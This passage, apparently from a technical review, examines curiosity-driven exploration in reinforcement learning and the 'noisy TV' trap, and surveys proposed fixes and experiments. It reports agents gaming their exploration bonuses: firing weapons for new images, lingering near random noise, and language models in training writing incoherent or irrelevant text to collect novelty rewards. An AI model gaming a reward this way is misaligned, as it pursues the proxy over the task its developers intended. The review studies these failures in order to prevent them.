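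Even the distracted agents sometimes did better than the agent without a bonus, which had failed in the maze without a television. A bonus that is vulnerable to noise may still be better than none if the reward is rare enough.

How often the distracted agents recover is much less certain. Burda and colleagues averaged three runs with different random seeds unless they stated otherwise. If one of three runs succeeds, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is about 1% to 91%. Three runs are enough to detect a drastic slowdown, but far too few to estimate what share of agents eventually escape.

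### Rewarding only what takes effort to reach

Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues (2018) describe an agent that has a remote control in a maze in *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability*. Each press shows a random image, perhaps from a fixed set. They call the resulting habit of repeated pressing "couch-potato" behaviour and try to prevent it by changing what counts as new.

Their agent stores selected observations from the current episode in a memory. A network estimates whether the agent could get from a stored observation to the present one within k steps. The training data are the agent's own experience, in which pairs of observations at most k steps apart are examples of "near" and pairs much further apart are examples of "far". The bonus is

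b = α(β − C)

where C is close to 1 if the present observation is near something in memory and close to 0 if it is far from everything. The scale α is positive, and Savinov and colleagues found that β = 0.5 works well when all episodes have the same length. An observation far from everything in memory then earns about 0.5α, while a near one costs the agent about 0.5α. A new channel is only one press away from the old one, so a correct estimate would make watching television unprofitable, however unpredictable the picture.

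The network has to learn that the channels are close together. With a fixed set of 30 pictures, it can train on many examples of one picture following another. If every picture is new, the images are unlike any in its training data, and the network may wrongly classify them as far away.

Savinov and colleagues compared their agent with ICM in mazes from DMLab, a set of three-dimensional test environments. The task was only to navigate, but the agents' nine actions included firing a weapon. The ICM agent learned to keep firing, which Savinov and colleagues describe as a way of creating interesting pictures for itself. Firing thus let the agent change what it saw, much as a remote control would.

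In newly generated mazes with a very sparse reward, the paper's agent reached the goal at least twice as often as the comparison methods. Without any task reward, it covered at least four times as much area as ICM. These experiments compared whole methods, so the firing habit may explain only part of the differences.

### Why random network distillation should escape

In the paper on random network distillation (RND), Burda and colleagues replace the forward model with a predictor that receives the current observation and must reproduce the output of a fixed, randomly initialised network for that observation. The correct output for a given observation never changes, so the prediction task involves no randomness.

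A forward model has to predict a coin flip before it happens. If heads and tails are coded as 1 and 0, its best prediction for a fair coin is 0.5, so its squared error stays at 0.25 however many flips it sees. RND makes its prediction after the coin has landed, when it predicts a fixed network's output for the picture of the coin. There are only two pictures, so the bonus is zero once the predictor has learned the output for both. The same applies to a television that shows 30 equally likely pictures. Even for a forward model with the correct probabilities, the next picture always has a surprisal of about 4.9 bits, but RND's bonus can fall to zero because the predictor can learn the outputs for all 30.

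This escape depends on the pictures repeating. If a television draws at random from 60,000 photographs, the next picture still has about a 98% chance of being new after 1,000 presses, and a 37% chance after 60,000. A screen with 10,000 random black or white pixels will practically never show the same picture twice. RND rewards observations unlike its training data because they usually indicate an unexplored place. A photograph the agent has never seen is also unlike that data, so it can earn a bonus too.

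Some new pictures earn larger bonuses than others. Burda and colleagues trained a predictor on a mixture of handwritten zeros and examples of another digit, then tested it on unseen examples of that other digit. Its error was smaller when the training mixture had included more examples of the digit. By the same logic, frames of static may become less rewarding fairly quickly because they share the same average brightness and texture, while varied photographs may stay rewarding for longer. But the error on a new frame can remain higher than the error on a corridor the agent has seen thousands of times, and rescaling can then enlarge the remaining bonus.

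Burda and colleagues discuss the objection that a good enough predictor could learn to copy the fixed network on every possible input. That would remove the bonus for undiscovered rooms as well as for static. RND works because its predictor generalises imperfectly, which also means that an endless supply of new pictures can keep producing a bonus.

### A room containing a random number

*Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (Bastankhah, Liu et al., 2025) tested RND with passive noise in a square maze of four rooms. The agent started in the top-left corner and had to reach the bottom-right corner. Its observation included an extra number, which was drawn at random between 0 and 11 at every step in the bottom-left room and was always 0 in the other rooms.

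The RND agent was trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm, and received both the bonus and a reward for reaching the goal. It was compared with an agent trained by single-goal contrastive reinforcement learning (SGCRL), which gets no reward or bonus but is given the state it has to reach. The SGCRL agent learns representations of the states in the maze and moves towards states whose representations resemble the goal's. At first, nearly all of them do. As the agent visits states without finding the goal, their representations become less like the goal's, so the agent moves on to other states.

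| | SGCRL | PPO with RND |
|---|---|---|
| Success without noise | 98% | 90% |
| Fall in success with noise | about 8% | about 11% |
| Share of cells visited without noise | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Share of cells visited with noise | 0.36 | 0.91 |

With noise, the two success rates were therefore about 90% and 80%. They fell by similar amounts, and the results were averaged over at least five seeds, so the difference between the falls is weak evidence that SGCRL resists noise better.

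The agents differed more in how they spent their time. The RND agent spent roughly two to four times as much of each episode in the noisy room as the SGCRL agent did, and this continued after it had found the goal. This ratio compares two agents in the same noisy maze, not each agent with and without noise, so some of the difference may come from SGCRL knowing its destination.

High coverage here is closer to a sign of poor exploration, although it usually indicates good exploration. The ordinary maze has 121 cells and the noisy one has 371, which fits a noisy room of 25 positions, each counted 11 times for different ranges of the random number. An agent can therefore visit new "cells" in that room by standing still. RND covered about 338 of the 371 cells. Only 96 cells lie outside the noisy room, so at least about 242 of the covered cells were inside it.

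By this count, 74% of all distinct states were in the noisy room, so an agent that tried to see every state equally often would spend about three quarters of its time there. Any bonus that rewards new states has this problem, even one that doesn't use prediction error. Bastankhah and colleagues show this in a second experiment, which had no randomness. They let the agents move freely along an extra dimension irrelevant to the task, and RND explored about 65% of the enlarged maze, compared with 40% for SGCRL. So RND may have spent time in the noisy room partly because its bonus rewards any new combination of numbers, random or not.

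A single random number is also a mild test of RND, because its predictor can learn the fixed network's output over the whole range from 0 to 11. Photographs provide far more variety. (Two of the researchers, Grace Liu and Benjamin Eysenbach, had also helped to introduce SGCRL, so this was partly a test of their own method.)

### Seven bonuses under action-triggered noise

Hou and colleagues compare more methods than the earlier experiments did, and they propose their own, Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM). In LPM, a second network predicts how large the forward model's error was before its latest update, and the bonus is this prediction minus the error after the update. This is similar to Schmidhuber's 1991 reward. Pathak and colleagues wrote in 2017 that they knew of no computationally feasible way to measure learning progress, and LPM is an attempt to provide one with only two networks.

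Their first test has no moving agent and measures only the bonuses. After a picture of a handwritten 0, the next picture is always the same 0, while after a picture of a 1, it is a random picture of a digit from 2 to 9. LPM's bonus fell to about zero for both after roughly 150 training steps. The aleatoric mapping agent (AMA) of Mavor-Parker and colleagues needed about 400 steps, and until then the difference between its two bonuses would have drawn an agent to the random case. A third method, EDT, rewards distance in time from earlier observations, much as Savinov and colleagues' method does. It kept giving the random case a larger bonus.

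The clearest results come from a version of MountainCar, a task in which the agent controls a car in a valley. Hou and colleagues divided the possible combinations of position and speed into 100 bins and counted how many bins each agent visited. In the noisy version, they added a second control. Whenever the agent set it above zero, the car froze and the agent received a random observation. The table gives the average over five seeds.

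| Method | Bins visited without noise | Bins visited with noise | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPM | 76.5% | 67.0% | 12.4% |
| Disagreement among several forward models | 91.2% | 61.0% | 33.1% |
| EDT | 82.2% | 53.5% | 34.9% |
| RND | 45.5% | 28.0% | 38.5% |
| AMA | 33.0% | 13.2% | 60.0% |
| EME, based on a distance between successive states | 89.2% | 32.5% | 63.6% |
| Error on inverse-dynamics features | 90.9% | 12.8% | 85.9% |

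Inverse-dynamics features had one of the best scores without noise and the worst with it. The drop agrees with the Unity result and is too large to be chance variation among five seeds, since the noisy scores had a spread of only about 3 percentage points. These features coped with static in 2017 but failed badly here, where an action produced the noise. RND also lost more than a third of its coverage, even though its target is deterministic.

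Attraction to noise probably does not explain all of these losses. The car cannot move while the noise is on, so an agent that set the new control at random would lose about half its driving time even if it had no preference for noise. LPM's loss of 12.4% shows that an agent can avoid most of this loss, but the results do not show whether agents that lost more were seeking the noise or had failed to learn to switch it off.

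LPM's lead is also less certain than its rank in the table suggests. With noise, LPM visited 67.0% of the bins with a spread of 14.6 points, while the disagreement method visited 61.0% with a spread of 5.0. If these spreads are standard deviations over five runs, the 6-point difference is smaller than its standard error of about 7. Without noise, four methods explored more than LPM.

Hou and colleagues also used MiniWorld, a three-dimensional environment, to build a three-room maze with 2,176 places the agent could visit. In the passive condition, a wall in the middle room showed random pixels. In the action-triggered condition, the idle action replaced the agent's whole view with a random photograph from CIFAR-10, a standard image dataset. They averaged the results over ten random seeds.

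LPM visited 1,434 places with the noisy wall and 1,340 with the photographs, more than any other method. EDT visited the most without noise, 1,276. Hou and colleagues report that LPM averaged 1,347.6 over the three conditions, which implies about 1,269 in the noise-free maze, close to EDT's total. LPM therefore visited about 13% more places when a wall showed static than without noise. Random pixels are unlikely to help an agent that ignores them, so differences of this size may be due to chance.

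The second-best method averaged about 1,252 over all three conditions. No method exceeded 1,276 in the noise-free maze, so this one must have averaged at least 1,240 in the two noisy conditions, a loss of less than 3%. Hou and colleagues write that every method except the best one did significantly worse in noisy conditions, especially with action-triggered noise. If the second-best method did significantly worse with the photographs, it must have gained almost as much with the noisy wall as it lost. The experiment is therefore much weaker evidence of a general collapse under noise than MountainCar is.

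They then tested several Atari games, each in its ordinary version and in a noisy version that added extra idle actions and again showed a random photograph whenever the agent idled. LPM had the best results in four of six comparisons. With noise, its score fell by 3.9% in Space Invaders and 4.7% in UpNDown, and rose by 0.3% in Ms. Pac-Man. EME had the highest score in the ordinary version of Space Invaders but scored zero in the noisy version, which is what we would expect if the agent idled continually and never shot. EME's bonus depends on how much successive states differ, and they differ greatly at every step when each photograph is replaced by an unrelated one.

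Showing a photograph also hides the game, so it could lower an agent's score even if the agent does not seek out noise. Training an agent on the same noisy games without a curiosity bonus would show how much of the drop in score comes from hiding the game.

Hou and colleagues tested all the rival methods themselves, and researchers usually know best how to tune their own method. AMA's poor result, for example, needs confirmation from other researchers, because AMA covered only 33% of the bins in MountainCar even without noise. The failure of inverse-dynamics features is more convincing because they worked very well in the same experiment until noise was added.

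### A full grid and no rival

*Temporal Representations for Exploration* (Mohamed, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reports no loss of coverage. Its method, C-TeC, learns similar representations for a state-action pair and the states that tend to follow it. The agent's bonus is the distance between the representation of its current state and action and that of a state it reaches later. This distance is large when the later state was hard to predict, so the bonus might also seem likely to reward static.

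Mohamed and colleagues argue that the representation does not retain the noise, because it is trained to tell which later states belong to which earlier ones, and static drawn afresh from the same distribution at every step does not help with that task. The argument resembles the one for inverse-dynamics features, except that the network has to recognise later states instead of actions. The representation may be more vulnerable to noise that persists, such as a random picture that stays on the screen for many steps, because the picture helps to link one moment to the next.

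Mohamed and colleagues tested C-TeC in a grid of 256 by 256 cells with a region of randomly coloured tiles. The agent eventually covered every state, so the noise did not trap it permanently in that grid. But they compared its coverage only with the maximum possible, not with that of another method. Without evidence that a prediction-error agent gets stuck in the same region, the noise may have been too weak or too easy to leave to be a serious test.

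### How much noise to add

The results of all these experiments depend on how much noise the designer adds and how easily the agent can reach it. In MountainCar, half the range of the new control sets off the noise, so an untrained agent can hardly avoid it. Bastankhah and colleagues put most of the maze's distinct states in one of its four rooms. These choices are reasonable for testing whether noise can cause a failure, because a rare or faint source might have no measurable effect in a few runs.

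How much reward an agent loses to added noise depends on how often it can trigger the noise and how much else there is to discover, so the 86% loss in MountainCar is not an estimate of what the same agent would lose in a warehouse or an ordinary video game. A designer could learn more by varying the noise in steps, for example by letting the remote control work once every 2, 10 or 100 steps, and recording at which setting the agent starts to reach its goal again. The designer could then compare that threshold with the randomness in a real task.

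Researchers need to measure real tasks to find out how common the problem is, because experiments with added noise cannot show this. Burda and colleagues added their television to the maze because they had not seen the problem in the games they tested.

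## Randomness already present in games, robots and language-model training

Burda and colleagues saw no sign of the trap in the games of their large-scale study. This is useful evidence about how often the trap appears on its own, but those games contain very little randomness. Researchers have since tried curiosity bonuses in slightly random games, on a robot arm and in training language models.

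### Curious agents in 48 Atari games

Burda and colleagues trained agents in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games. In most of these the agents received only the prediction-error bonus, and the researchers used the game score purely to judge the result. With inverse-dynamics features, the agents outscored a random player in 75% of the Atari games, and with random features in 70%. (A caption in the same paper gives 71% and 67%, apparently counting games in which the agent was ahead for most of its training.)

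In Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, and the remaining pattern becomes more complicated as bricks disappear. An agent seeking prediction errors therefore breaks bricks, which also scores points. It avoids losing because a new game starts with the full wall, which it has seen many times. Burda and colleagues suggest that this happens because designers build games so that novelty and points go together.

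This makes the score a poor way to tell whether an agent is stuck on noise. In Pong, the rallies grew longer while the score levelled off, because the agent was maximising bounces instead of points. It may have been earning rewards for errors on a ball it could never predict exactly, or for reaching positions that were new to it. In roughly a quarter of the Atari games, the agents did no better than a random player. Burda and colleagues attribute this to scores that have little to do with exploration and to agents that explored badly. Attraction to unpredictable events could be one reason for exploring badly, but the researchers give no figures for how long agents spent on them.

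Agents whose forward model predicted raw pixels did badly in all nine games used to compare features, which looks like a related failure. Burda and colleagues suspect that small, irrelevant details dominated the prediction errors, which can happen even when nothing in the image is random.

The study also produced a noisy television by accident. When two curiosity-driven agents played each other at Pong, their rallies became so long that they broke the emulator, the program that imitates the old console. The background then changed colour at random, and the game stopped responding to the agents' actions. This doesn't show that curiosity led the agents to the noise, because longer rallies already gave them a reason to keep playing. Their behaviour after the colours started can't show whether they preferred the noise, because they could no longer influence the game.

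### Why a nearly deterministic game hides the trap

An Atari emulator normally produces the same next frame whenever it starts from the same internal state and receives the same action. A forward model with enough information and capacity can therefore reduce its prediction error to zero. The main exception is when a game restarts, because the starting position can vary.

That exception is hard to exploit. Suppose each random start gives a squared error of 10, and an agent needs at least 100 steps to lose a game on purpose. Losing repeatedly would give it an average reward of at most 0.1 per step from the random starts, and it would spend the other steps in the part of the game it predicts best. It would get more reward from exploring almost any new room.

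The screen may still omit information the model needs. If a hidden counter decides where the next enemy appears, a model that sees only the last four frames cannot predict the location, even though the game is deterministic. Burda and colleagues' negative result is mild evidence that missing information rarely ruins exploration in Atari games. It provides almost no evidence about true randomness, which the games mostly lacked.

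### Sticky actions

Sticky actions add a small amount of randomness throughout an Atari game. With some fixed probability, the game repeats the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. If the agent was moving a paddle left and now presses right, the paddle will sometimes keep moving left, and no model can predict when.

Let p be the probability of a repeat and d the distance between the features of the two possible next observations. The noise floor under squared error is then

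p(1 − p)d²

If p is one quarter and the paddle moves one unit either way, the two possible positions are 2 units apart and the noise floor is 0.1875 × 4 = 0.75. If the agent presses left again, both possibilities lead to the same position, so there is no noise. The randomness therefore affects every step where the agent changes its action and that change affects the outcome.

Holding each action for several frames reduces the effect. Burda and colleagues' Atari agents held each action for four frames. If the game made a new draw at every frame, with p still at one quarter, a new action would start late a quarter of the time but would fail to take effect at all only 0.4% of the time. Most late actions would start just one frame late.

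This is a much weaker distraction than a television with thousands of pictures. One draw between two outcomes has an average surprisal of at most 1 bit, and 0.81 bits when p is one quarter. The noise is also spread across the whole game, so it can attract the agent only through differences in d, the distance between the two outcomes. This distance is small in an empty corridor and large where one movement decides whether the agent hits the ball. An error bonus would therefore reward the agent for going where actions matter and for switching between actions there, which might help in some games.

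Sticky actions make the controls unreliable and the game harder for every player, so a lower score does not prove that the agent is seeking noise. Comparing two bonuses in the same game with sticky actions is more informative, especially if both perform about equally well in the ordinary version.

### Rewarding disagreement instead of error

Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, made this kind of comparison. They train several forward models and reward the agent where the models' predictions differ:

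rⁱ = (1/k) Σ ‖fⱼ(xₜ, aₜ) − f̄(xₜ, aₜ)‖²

Here k is the number of models (five in their experiments), fⱼ is the prediction of model j, and f̄ is the average prediction. Each model starts with different random weights and trains on a different random sample of the agent's experience. The models' predictions differ in a new place and converge with enough data. Random outcomes should not prevent this convergence, because every model learns to predict the same mean.

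Suppose a fair coin is coded as 0 and 1, and each of the five models predicts the next flip using the mean of its own random sample, drawn with replacement from the flips so far. Their expected disagreement is about 0.018 after 10 flips and 0.002 after 100, but each model's expected squared error never falls below 0.25. The bonus shrinks because it measures how much the predictions differ from each other, not how far they are from the outcome.

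Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta first tested the disagreement bonus in the ordinary, nearly deterministic Atari games to check that it didn't hurt performance. In most of them, it did as well as prediction error or slightly better. They then tested it in settings with randomness, including a stochastic version of the Atari games and a task with handwritten digits, and report that it does not get stuck there. The digits serve as a control because the experimenter decides exactly which transitions are random. The games are closer to a practical task, but a score can improve for reasons unrelated to noise. The results from the ordinary games help here because if two bonuses perform about equally without randomness and one is clearly better with it, noise is the most likely reason for the difference.

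A bonus that rewarded differences in the size of the models' errors, instead of differences in their predictions, did significantly worse even in the ordinary games. If the true value is 0.5 and one model predicts 0.3 and another 0.7, their errors are the same size, so this bonus is zero even though the models disagree.

Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta also hoped to avoid rewarding events that are merely too hard to predict. Their example is a robot with a bunch of keys, which could play with the keys forever because it never learns where each one will land. If all five models converge on the same average prediction, the disagreement bonus disappears and the robot can move on. As with learning-progress rewards, the robot may also abandon something it could have learned with more time.

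The robot trial in the paper is less direct evidence about noise. A Sawyer arm with seven joints learned to interact with objects without any external reward. Slips of the arm and flicker in the camera already supplied randomness, but the trial mainly tested efficiency. Since the disagreement bonus does not depend on the next observation, the researchers could calculate how to change the policy to increase the bonus instead of estimating this by trial and error. Any faster learning was therefore not necessarily due to ignoring noise. Their version of this training also considered only the near future, so the trial could hardly show whether a robot would cross a room to reach something unpredictable.

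In later work, the disagreement bonus came second to Hou and colleagues' own method in noisy MountainCar, but Young's card problem showed that models' predictions can agree too soon. Researchers have also used sticky-action games to test *Curiosity in Hindsight*, a method for removing noise from the bonus. In 2025, Hou and colleagues still described robust exploration around noisy televisions as an open problem.

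### Language models that write their own next state

Several groups have recently added curiosity bonuses to the training of large language models. These models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the text so far is the state and the next token is the action. In training for reasoning, the reward often depends only on whether the final answer is correct. Models trained this way tend to settle early on a narrow range of solutions, and the bonus is meant to keep them trying others.

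When a language model generates text, the next state is the old text with the chosen token added at the end, so the transition is not random. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, that all the randomness therefore lies in the model's choices. A perfect forward model that knew the chosen token would make no errors.

*Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Sun, Chai and colleagues, 2025) does use a forward model's prediction error. A small network receives a numerical summary of the text so far and the chosen token, and predicts the summary of the extended text. The language model receives the error as a bonus only when the chosen token was not its most likely choice. Randomness cannot keep this error high, but the small network may lack capacity or, like the lamp model given only one switch, information.

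Sun and colleagues write that error-seeking agents are attracted to stochastic transitions, "which correspond to novel states". This equates uncertainty due to randomness with uncertainty due to novelty, though it does little harm when transitions are deterministic. In a summarisation task, their bonus raised a measure of word variety by 33% for one model and 15% for a larger one, without lowering the quality score that training also rewarded. They did not test the bonus with a source of noise.

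### A bonus for the model's own surprise

Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, reward an answer that the model itself considered unlikely. The bonus for an answer of T tokens is the negative average log-probability of those tokens:

B = −(1/T) Σ log π(oₜ | question and earlier tokens)

Here π is the probability that the language model gave to the token oₜ it chose. The formula has the form of surprisal, but the language model is both the predictor and the process being predicted, so the divergence between the two is zero. The expected bonus at each step is therefore only entropy, the part of expected surprisal that a forward-model bonus should exclude.

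The bonus for unlikely output is meant to stop the model from becoming too sure of itself too early. Dai and colleagues show that it favours the less likely correct answers and penalises confident wrong answers most. But the model controls its own randomness, so it could in principle earn the bonus by generating noise. If the bonus is the negative natural logarithm of a token's probability, a token to which the model gave a probability of 0.9 earns about 0.1, while one chosen uniformly at random from 100,000 earns 11.5.

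To prevent this, they cap the bonus. If r is the reward for the answer, the total is

r + ω min(|r|/κ, αB)

where α scales the bonus, κ sets the cap and ω is a weight that usually falls during training. With κ at 5 and ω at 1, a correct answer worth 1 can gain at most 0.2, however strange its wording.

The cap may limit the bonus's influence less than it appears to. Dai and colleagues use the bonus with GRPO, a method that has the model write a group of answers to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. If all four answers in a group are correct and their total rewards, including the bonus, are 1.05, 1.05, 1.15 and 1.15, the training signals are −1, −1, 1 and 1. These are as large as the signals in a group split evenly between right and wrong answers. Unless the training discards groups whose answers are all correct, the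 bonus alone determines what the model learns from them.

On four sets of maths problems, the bonus raised the average score from 48.2% to 50.6%. With a constant weight ω, the average stayed at 48.2% and the model's entropy kept fluctuating. Either a lasting distraction or unstable training could produce this result. Dai and colleagues also tried a bonus based on disagreement among several estimates of future reward, which shrank by itself as training went on.

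### Counting with coin flips

*Count Counts* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents MERCI, a method that deliberately adds noise to estimate how often the model has already been in a similar state. At every visit to a state, the computer flips 20 coins, coded as 1 and −1, and a second network tries to predict them from the state. For each coin, the prediction that best fits the earlier flips is their mean. After n visits, the square of that mean is 1/n on average, while the expected squared error on the next flip is 1 + 1/n.

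A prediction-error bonus would include both terms and never fall below 1. MERCI uses the size of the prediction instead, which leaves only the 1/n term. Its bonus can therefore shrink toward zero as n grows, even though the prediction targets are pure noise.

The bonus fades only for text that resembles earlier text. As with random network distillation, an endless supply of new material can keep the bonus high, and a language model can always produce another odd string of characters. Zhang and colleagues apply three filters. In the maths experiments, the first keeps the 30% of tokens with the highest scores in each answer. The second keeps only unbroken runs of such tokens, discarding isolated spikes. The third removes content unrelated to the problem, such as computer code the model cannot run, pointless repetition and rare characters that serve only to collect the bonus. MERCI also adds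 its bonus after GRPO's normalisation and limits it to a fraction of the existing signal, so a group of equally good answers gets no bonus.

The table gives the average share of correct answers on six sets of maths problems.

| Training | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| GRPO without a bonus | 40.5% |
| MERCI without the third filter | 38.9% |
| MERCI without the first two filters | 41.2% |
| Full MERCI | 42.2% |

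Without the filter for irrelevant content, the bonus did more harm than good. This is probably the closest example in this work to a naturally occurring noisy television, since nobody added the irrelevant text deliberately. But the scores do not show how much irrelevant text the model wrote or whether the bonus made it write more. Code in a maths answer is also novel rather than random, and someone had to decide in advance that it was useless.

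Other designers take similar precautions. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) describes a novelty bonus capped at 20% of the maximum reward. Only correct answers receive the bonus, so the model earns nothing for novel but wrong reasoning. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) adds a penalty so that a few extremely improbable tokens cannot dominate the bonus.

### What nobody seems to have measured

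No published study seems to have tested whether a language model with a curiosity bonus seeks out randomness it cannot learn to predict. Yang and colleagues warn that a model can inflate a token-level bonus by writing incoherent text, and note that nobody has compared these bonuses on a shared benchmark. The closest measurement is of a plain entropy bonus, which rewards a model for spreading its probabilities more evenly. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) reports that this bonus amplified irrelevant tokens but did little to restore useful, unlikely ones such as "wait" and "perhaps".

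The question matters more when models use tools, because a search engine or a program adds text that the model did not choose, so the next state can be truly unpredictable. A model could trigger this noise repeatedly by calling the tool again, as an agent does with a remote control. *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applies the coin-flip counts to models with tools, but trains the counting network only on text the model wrote, leaving out the tools' responses. This removes the most direct way for random responses to earn a bonus, though a response can still influence what the model writes next.

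Researchers could use records of ordinary training to measure how often models repeat useless tool calls, which they cannot learn from an experiment with planted noise. A model may repeat a search because the curiosity bonus rewards it, because the first search failed, or because its earlier training contained many repeated searches, and the records could not distinguish these causes. To separate them, researchers could offer a tool that returns only random text and count the calls with and without the bonus.

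## Estimating the noise and subtracting it from the bonus

On average, a prediction-error bonus equals the noise floor plus the error that further learning would remove. If the noise floor keeps an agent in front of a television, subtracting it from the bonus should let the agent leave. If the agent stays anyway, the explanation is incomplete.

This is easiest to check in a world whose designer knows the noise floor. In Bhaskara and Wang's grid, the noise floor is 0 in the half with fixed pictures and about 7.07 in the half with random ones. An agent with the raw prediction error as its bonus spent practically no time in the fixed half after 15,000 steps. Bhaskara and Wang then subtracted 7.07 from the bonus in the random cells, replaced negative results with zero, and changed nothing else. An agent with this adjusted bonus spent 95% of its last 5,000 steps in the fixed half.

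This directly supports the diagnosis, but only in one small grid. In other environments, nobody can look up the noise floor, so the agent has to estimate it.

### Predicting the variance along with the picture

Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2022), in *How to Stay Curious while avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation*, let the forward model estimate its own noise. Their aleatoric mapping agent (AMA) has a network with two outputs, or heads. One head predicts the mean μ of each pixel and the other predicts its variance v. The bonus is

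rⁱ = Σ(y − μ)² − ηΣv

Here y is the actual value of the pixel, the sums run over all pixels, and η sets how much of the predicted variance to subtract. For a random black-or-white pixel that the model has learned to predict as grey, the squared error and the variance are both 0.25, so the bonus is zero when η is 1.

The network has to learn the variance from its own errors. For each pixel, the training loss is

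(y − μ)²/v + λ log v

In the first term, an error adds less to the loss if the network predicted a high variance. The second term stops the network from predicting a high variance everywhere, and λ sets its weight. If a pixel's average squared error is E and its predicted variance is v, the average loss is E/v + λ log v, which is smallest at v = E/λ. When λ is 1, the predicted variance therefore converges to the average squared error.

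The bonus can disappear too early, because E is the error of the current mean prediction and so includes what the model has yet to learn as well as the noise. Suppose a new room produces an average squared error of 10, all of it learnable. If the variance head learns to predict an error of 10 before the mean head learns to predict the room, the bonus drops to zero. A high predicted variance also slows the mean head's learning, because the loss divides its errors by v.

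Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that their method is not guaranteed to separate the two kinds of error cleanly. They add that variance estimates can be unreliable for unfamiliar data, which is a problem for a method meant to guide agents into unfamiliar places.

### Results on digits, grids and games

A test without an acting agent used the same kind of digit pairs as Hou and colleagues' later test, where only a 1 led to a random picture. A network trained only on squared error kept producing much larger bonuses for the random pairs. The two-headed network learned to predict a high variance for those pairs, and its bonuses for the two kinds of pair became equal.

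The next test used MiniGrid, a set of small worlds made of tiles, rooms and doors. An otherwise useless action filled about half of the next observation with random numbers. Without this noise, AMA and a plain prediction-error agent both visited more states than an agent with no bonus. When the noise was added, the plain agent visited far fewer states, while AMA visited about as many as before. An agent rewarded for disagreement among several forward models also explored well despite the noise, but one using random network distillation (RND) did not.

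In Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders, the agents trained on the bonus alone, and an extra action replaced the next frame with a random photograph. AMA did much better than every other method when this action was available. Without it, AMA roughly matched plain prediction error on pixels, but RND and inverse-dynamics features did better than both.

The disagreement bonus failed in these games, and in Mario it did even worse when the television showed random pixels instead of photographs. Mavor-Parker and colleagues suggest that both RND and disagreement fail when the television can show too many different pictures. This is expected for RND, but disagreement should fade as the models converge. It probably persists because the models also receive the current frame as input. While the television is on, that frame is a picture they haven't been trained on, and networks whose predictions match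 on familiar inputs can still make different predictions on an unfamiliar one.

### How much AMA really subtracts

If the variance head minimises its loss, the bonus subtracts η/λ times the average squared error. Mavor-Parker and colleagues don't calculate this ratio, but they report results for several values of η and λ. The results below are the greatest distance reached in Mario and the number of new states visited in MiniGrid.

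| Game | η | λ | Multiple of the error subtracted | Result without noise | Result with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mario | 2 | 0.1 | 20 | 598 | 641 |
| Mario | 2 | 1 | 2 | 616 | 715 |
| Mario | 1 | 1 | 1 | 725 | 814 |
| Mario | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 568 | 516 |
| Mario | 2 | 10 | 0.2 | 1,092 | 451 |
| MiniGrid | 2 | 0.1 | 20 | 115 | 107 |
| MiniGrid | 1 | 0.1 | 10 | 100 | 92 |
| MiniGrid | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 | 100 | 70 |
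| MiniGrid | 1 | 1 | 1 | 85 | 5 |
| MiniGrid | 1 | 10 | 0.1 | 44 | 3 |

The Mario results fit the theory fairly well. Noise hurt the agent only when the multiple was below 1, which left part of the noise floor in the bonus. Without noise, the agent went farthest with the smallest multiple. This suggests that subtraction reduces the agent's progress, although the result for a multiple of 0.5 does not fit that pattern.

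In MiniGrid, subtracting exactly the average error did not work at all, and the agent had to subtract at least 5 times that amount. Mavor-Parker and colleagues explain that MiniGrid's observations are very sparse, which makes the network less likely to predict a high variance, so they lowered λ.

Their main results therefore come from agents that subtracted 10 times the noise floor in MiniGrid and twice the noise floor in the two games. At twice the noise floor, a television whose noise the agent has learned to expect gives a negative bonus on average, so the agent has a reason to avoid it. These experiments show that an agent can escape the television if it learns where to expect errors and discounts them heavily. They are weaker evidence that subtracting the noise floor alone would be enough.

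### A trap already present in Bank Heist

Mavor-Parker and colleagues also found a trap that nobody had planted. In the Atari game Bank Heist, the player drives through mazes, robs banks and drops dynamite to stop the police. Whenever the car leaves one maze and enters another, the banks appear in new places. In published videos, an agent with inverse-dynamics features kept driving in and out while dropping dynamite, since it could predict neither the banks nor the explosions. (The emulator may well calculate both from information that the screen doesn't show. The forward model's errors persist either way.)

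The researchers measured how much of the maze the car covered in each episode. The agent with inverse-dynamics features started exploring but then fell into the trap. When they added a variance head to the same features, with η and λ both set to 1, the agent avoided the trap. This is a better test of subtraction than the games with a television, because the features stayed the same and the multiple was 1.

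The version of AMA that predicts pixels was less consistent. It discovered that the police leave the car alone if it robs no banks, so it could explore in very long episodes. Two of the five training runs then covered the maze well, two did extremely well, and one stopped exploring. Most of the other methods seemed fairly unaffected by the trap, though none explored much. So even a natural trap may catch only some curious agents.

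AMA has done worse in other hands, as in Hou and colleagues' noisy MountainCar test.

### Explaining the outcome afterwards

*Curiosity in Hindsight* (Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues, 2022) also describes a way to avoid estimating the size of the noise. The model is given the random part of each outcome after the event, and the agent is rewarded only for what the model still gets wrong. The paper's example is a bet on a hidden die. Someone who bets on a six and loses could not have predicted the loss, but can conclude that the die showed a number from 1 to 5. With that information, anyone who knows the rules could predict the loss, so another bet would teach them nothing about the game.

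The method treats the next state x′ as a fixed function of the current state x, the action a and a hidden random quantity z:

x′ = f(x, a, z)

In the betting game, z is the roll of the die and f is the rules. Any random environment can be written in this form, with a z that is independent of the state and the action. The agent doesn't observe z, so one network, the generator, estimates it from the whole transition. Another network, the reconstructor, reconstructs x′ from x, a and this estimate. The reconstructor's squared error replaces the prediction error in the bonus.

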